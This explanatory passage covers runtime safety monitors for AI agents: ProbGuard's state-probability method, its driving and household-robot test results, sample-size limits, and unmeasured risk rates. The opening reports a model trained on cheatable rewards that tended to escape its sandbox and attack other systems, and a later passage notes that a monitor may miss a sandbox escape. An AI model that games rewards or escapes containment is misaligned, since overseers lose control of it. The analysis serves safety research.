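Two agents can have the same paths to a catastrophe but very different chances of taking one. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated tests, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Before that training, the same model misbehaved less.

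Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, estimate this kind of risk while an agent runs:

1. An expert describes each situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether a stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and the expert marks some states as unsafe.
2. The program records 30 runs of a task and counts the moves between states. In a stove example, 31 of 184 moves from one state led to a state with the stove on, which gives a probability of about 17%.
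3. During a new run, the monitor calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If this falls below a threshold θ, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

This is the same probability of catastrophe as before, but usually without the k-step limit, so further training can make the estimates out of date.

The first test used Apollo, a driving system that isn't based on a language model. The table shows how far in advance the monitor predicted violations in seven scenarios and how often it raised an alarm on safe drives.

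| Threshold θ | Warning before a collision (two scenarios) | Warning before breaking a traffic law (five scenarios) | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.34 s and 12.57 s | 0.01 to 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.76 s and 23.02 s | 0.01 to 15.84 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 23.87 s and 38.66 s | 0.77 to 21.06 s | 100% |

The longest warning came at a threshold that also flagged every safe drive, so it has little practical value. At the threshold that gave no false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second ahead, but the car in the earlier braking example needs 2.5 seconds to stop.

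In the second test, the language model GPT-4o-mini controlled a simulated household robot. Without a monitor, it behaved unsafely in 41% of cases and completed 59% of its tasks. Stopping it whenever the estimated probability of staying safe fell below 0.9 cut unsafe behaviour to 2.6%, but also cut completion to 10%. Adding a warning to the prompt instead, at the same threshold, resulted in 14% unsafe behaviour and 48% completion. Many of the stopped tasks therefore probably had a safer solution.

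Thirty runs are too few to measure rare disasters. Suppose a state has three possible next states, one of them unsafe, and an agent passes through it 30 times without making the unsafe move. For the household robot, the program adds one to every count, so the unsafe move gets a probability of 1/33, or about 3%. For the car it adds nothing, so the probability is zero. We can't tell from the recorded runs which figure is closer to the truth. Wang and Wei calculate that the household monitor would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to limit the error to 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. Even that error would be far too large for a catastrophe that should happen less than once in a million runs.

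Wang and Wei did not test agents with shells, browsers or network access. The expert might record whether such an agent has read confidential data and whether it can reach the internet. But if the expert believes a sandbox is sealed, the monitor may treat escape as impossible until it has happened.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. It made this claim in hindsight, about one known incident. Anthropic's new classifier blocks a suspected escape before the tool call runs. Neither company gives a false-alarm rate in the posts that describe these monitors.

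### The missing visit rate

Wang and Wei don't measure ε, and neither do Waghmare and Sufi. OpenAI and Anthropic don't report it in their accounts of the incidents. It is unclear whether anyone has measured it for agents that use software tools.

The closest available figures don't directly measure how near an optimal agent comes to catastrophe. The 22% of calls that needed approval came from one model, not an optimal policy, and included largely reversible actions. In the household test, stopping the robot at a threshold of 0.9 eliminated about 82% of its successful tasks, so most of its successful runs probably entered the danger zone at that threshold, but a better agent might have avoided it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 test in which even the safest agent had tool-related failures 23.9% of the time, but that figure doesn't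 measure time spent near a catastrophe.

A designer can more easily measure how much worse the agent performs without a dangerous permission. She could train and test agents on the same tasks with and without network access. If they solve 80% of the tasks with it and 79% without it, removing it lowers their success rate by about one percentage point, whatever ε is. She should first exclude tasks with no legitimate solution, because an agent that solves those by crossing a boundary would make the permission look more valuable than it is.
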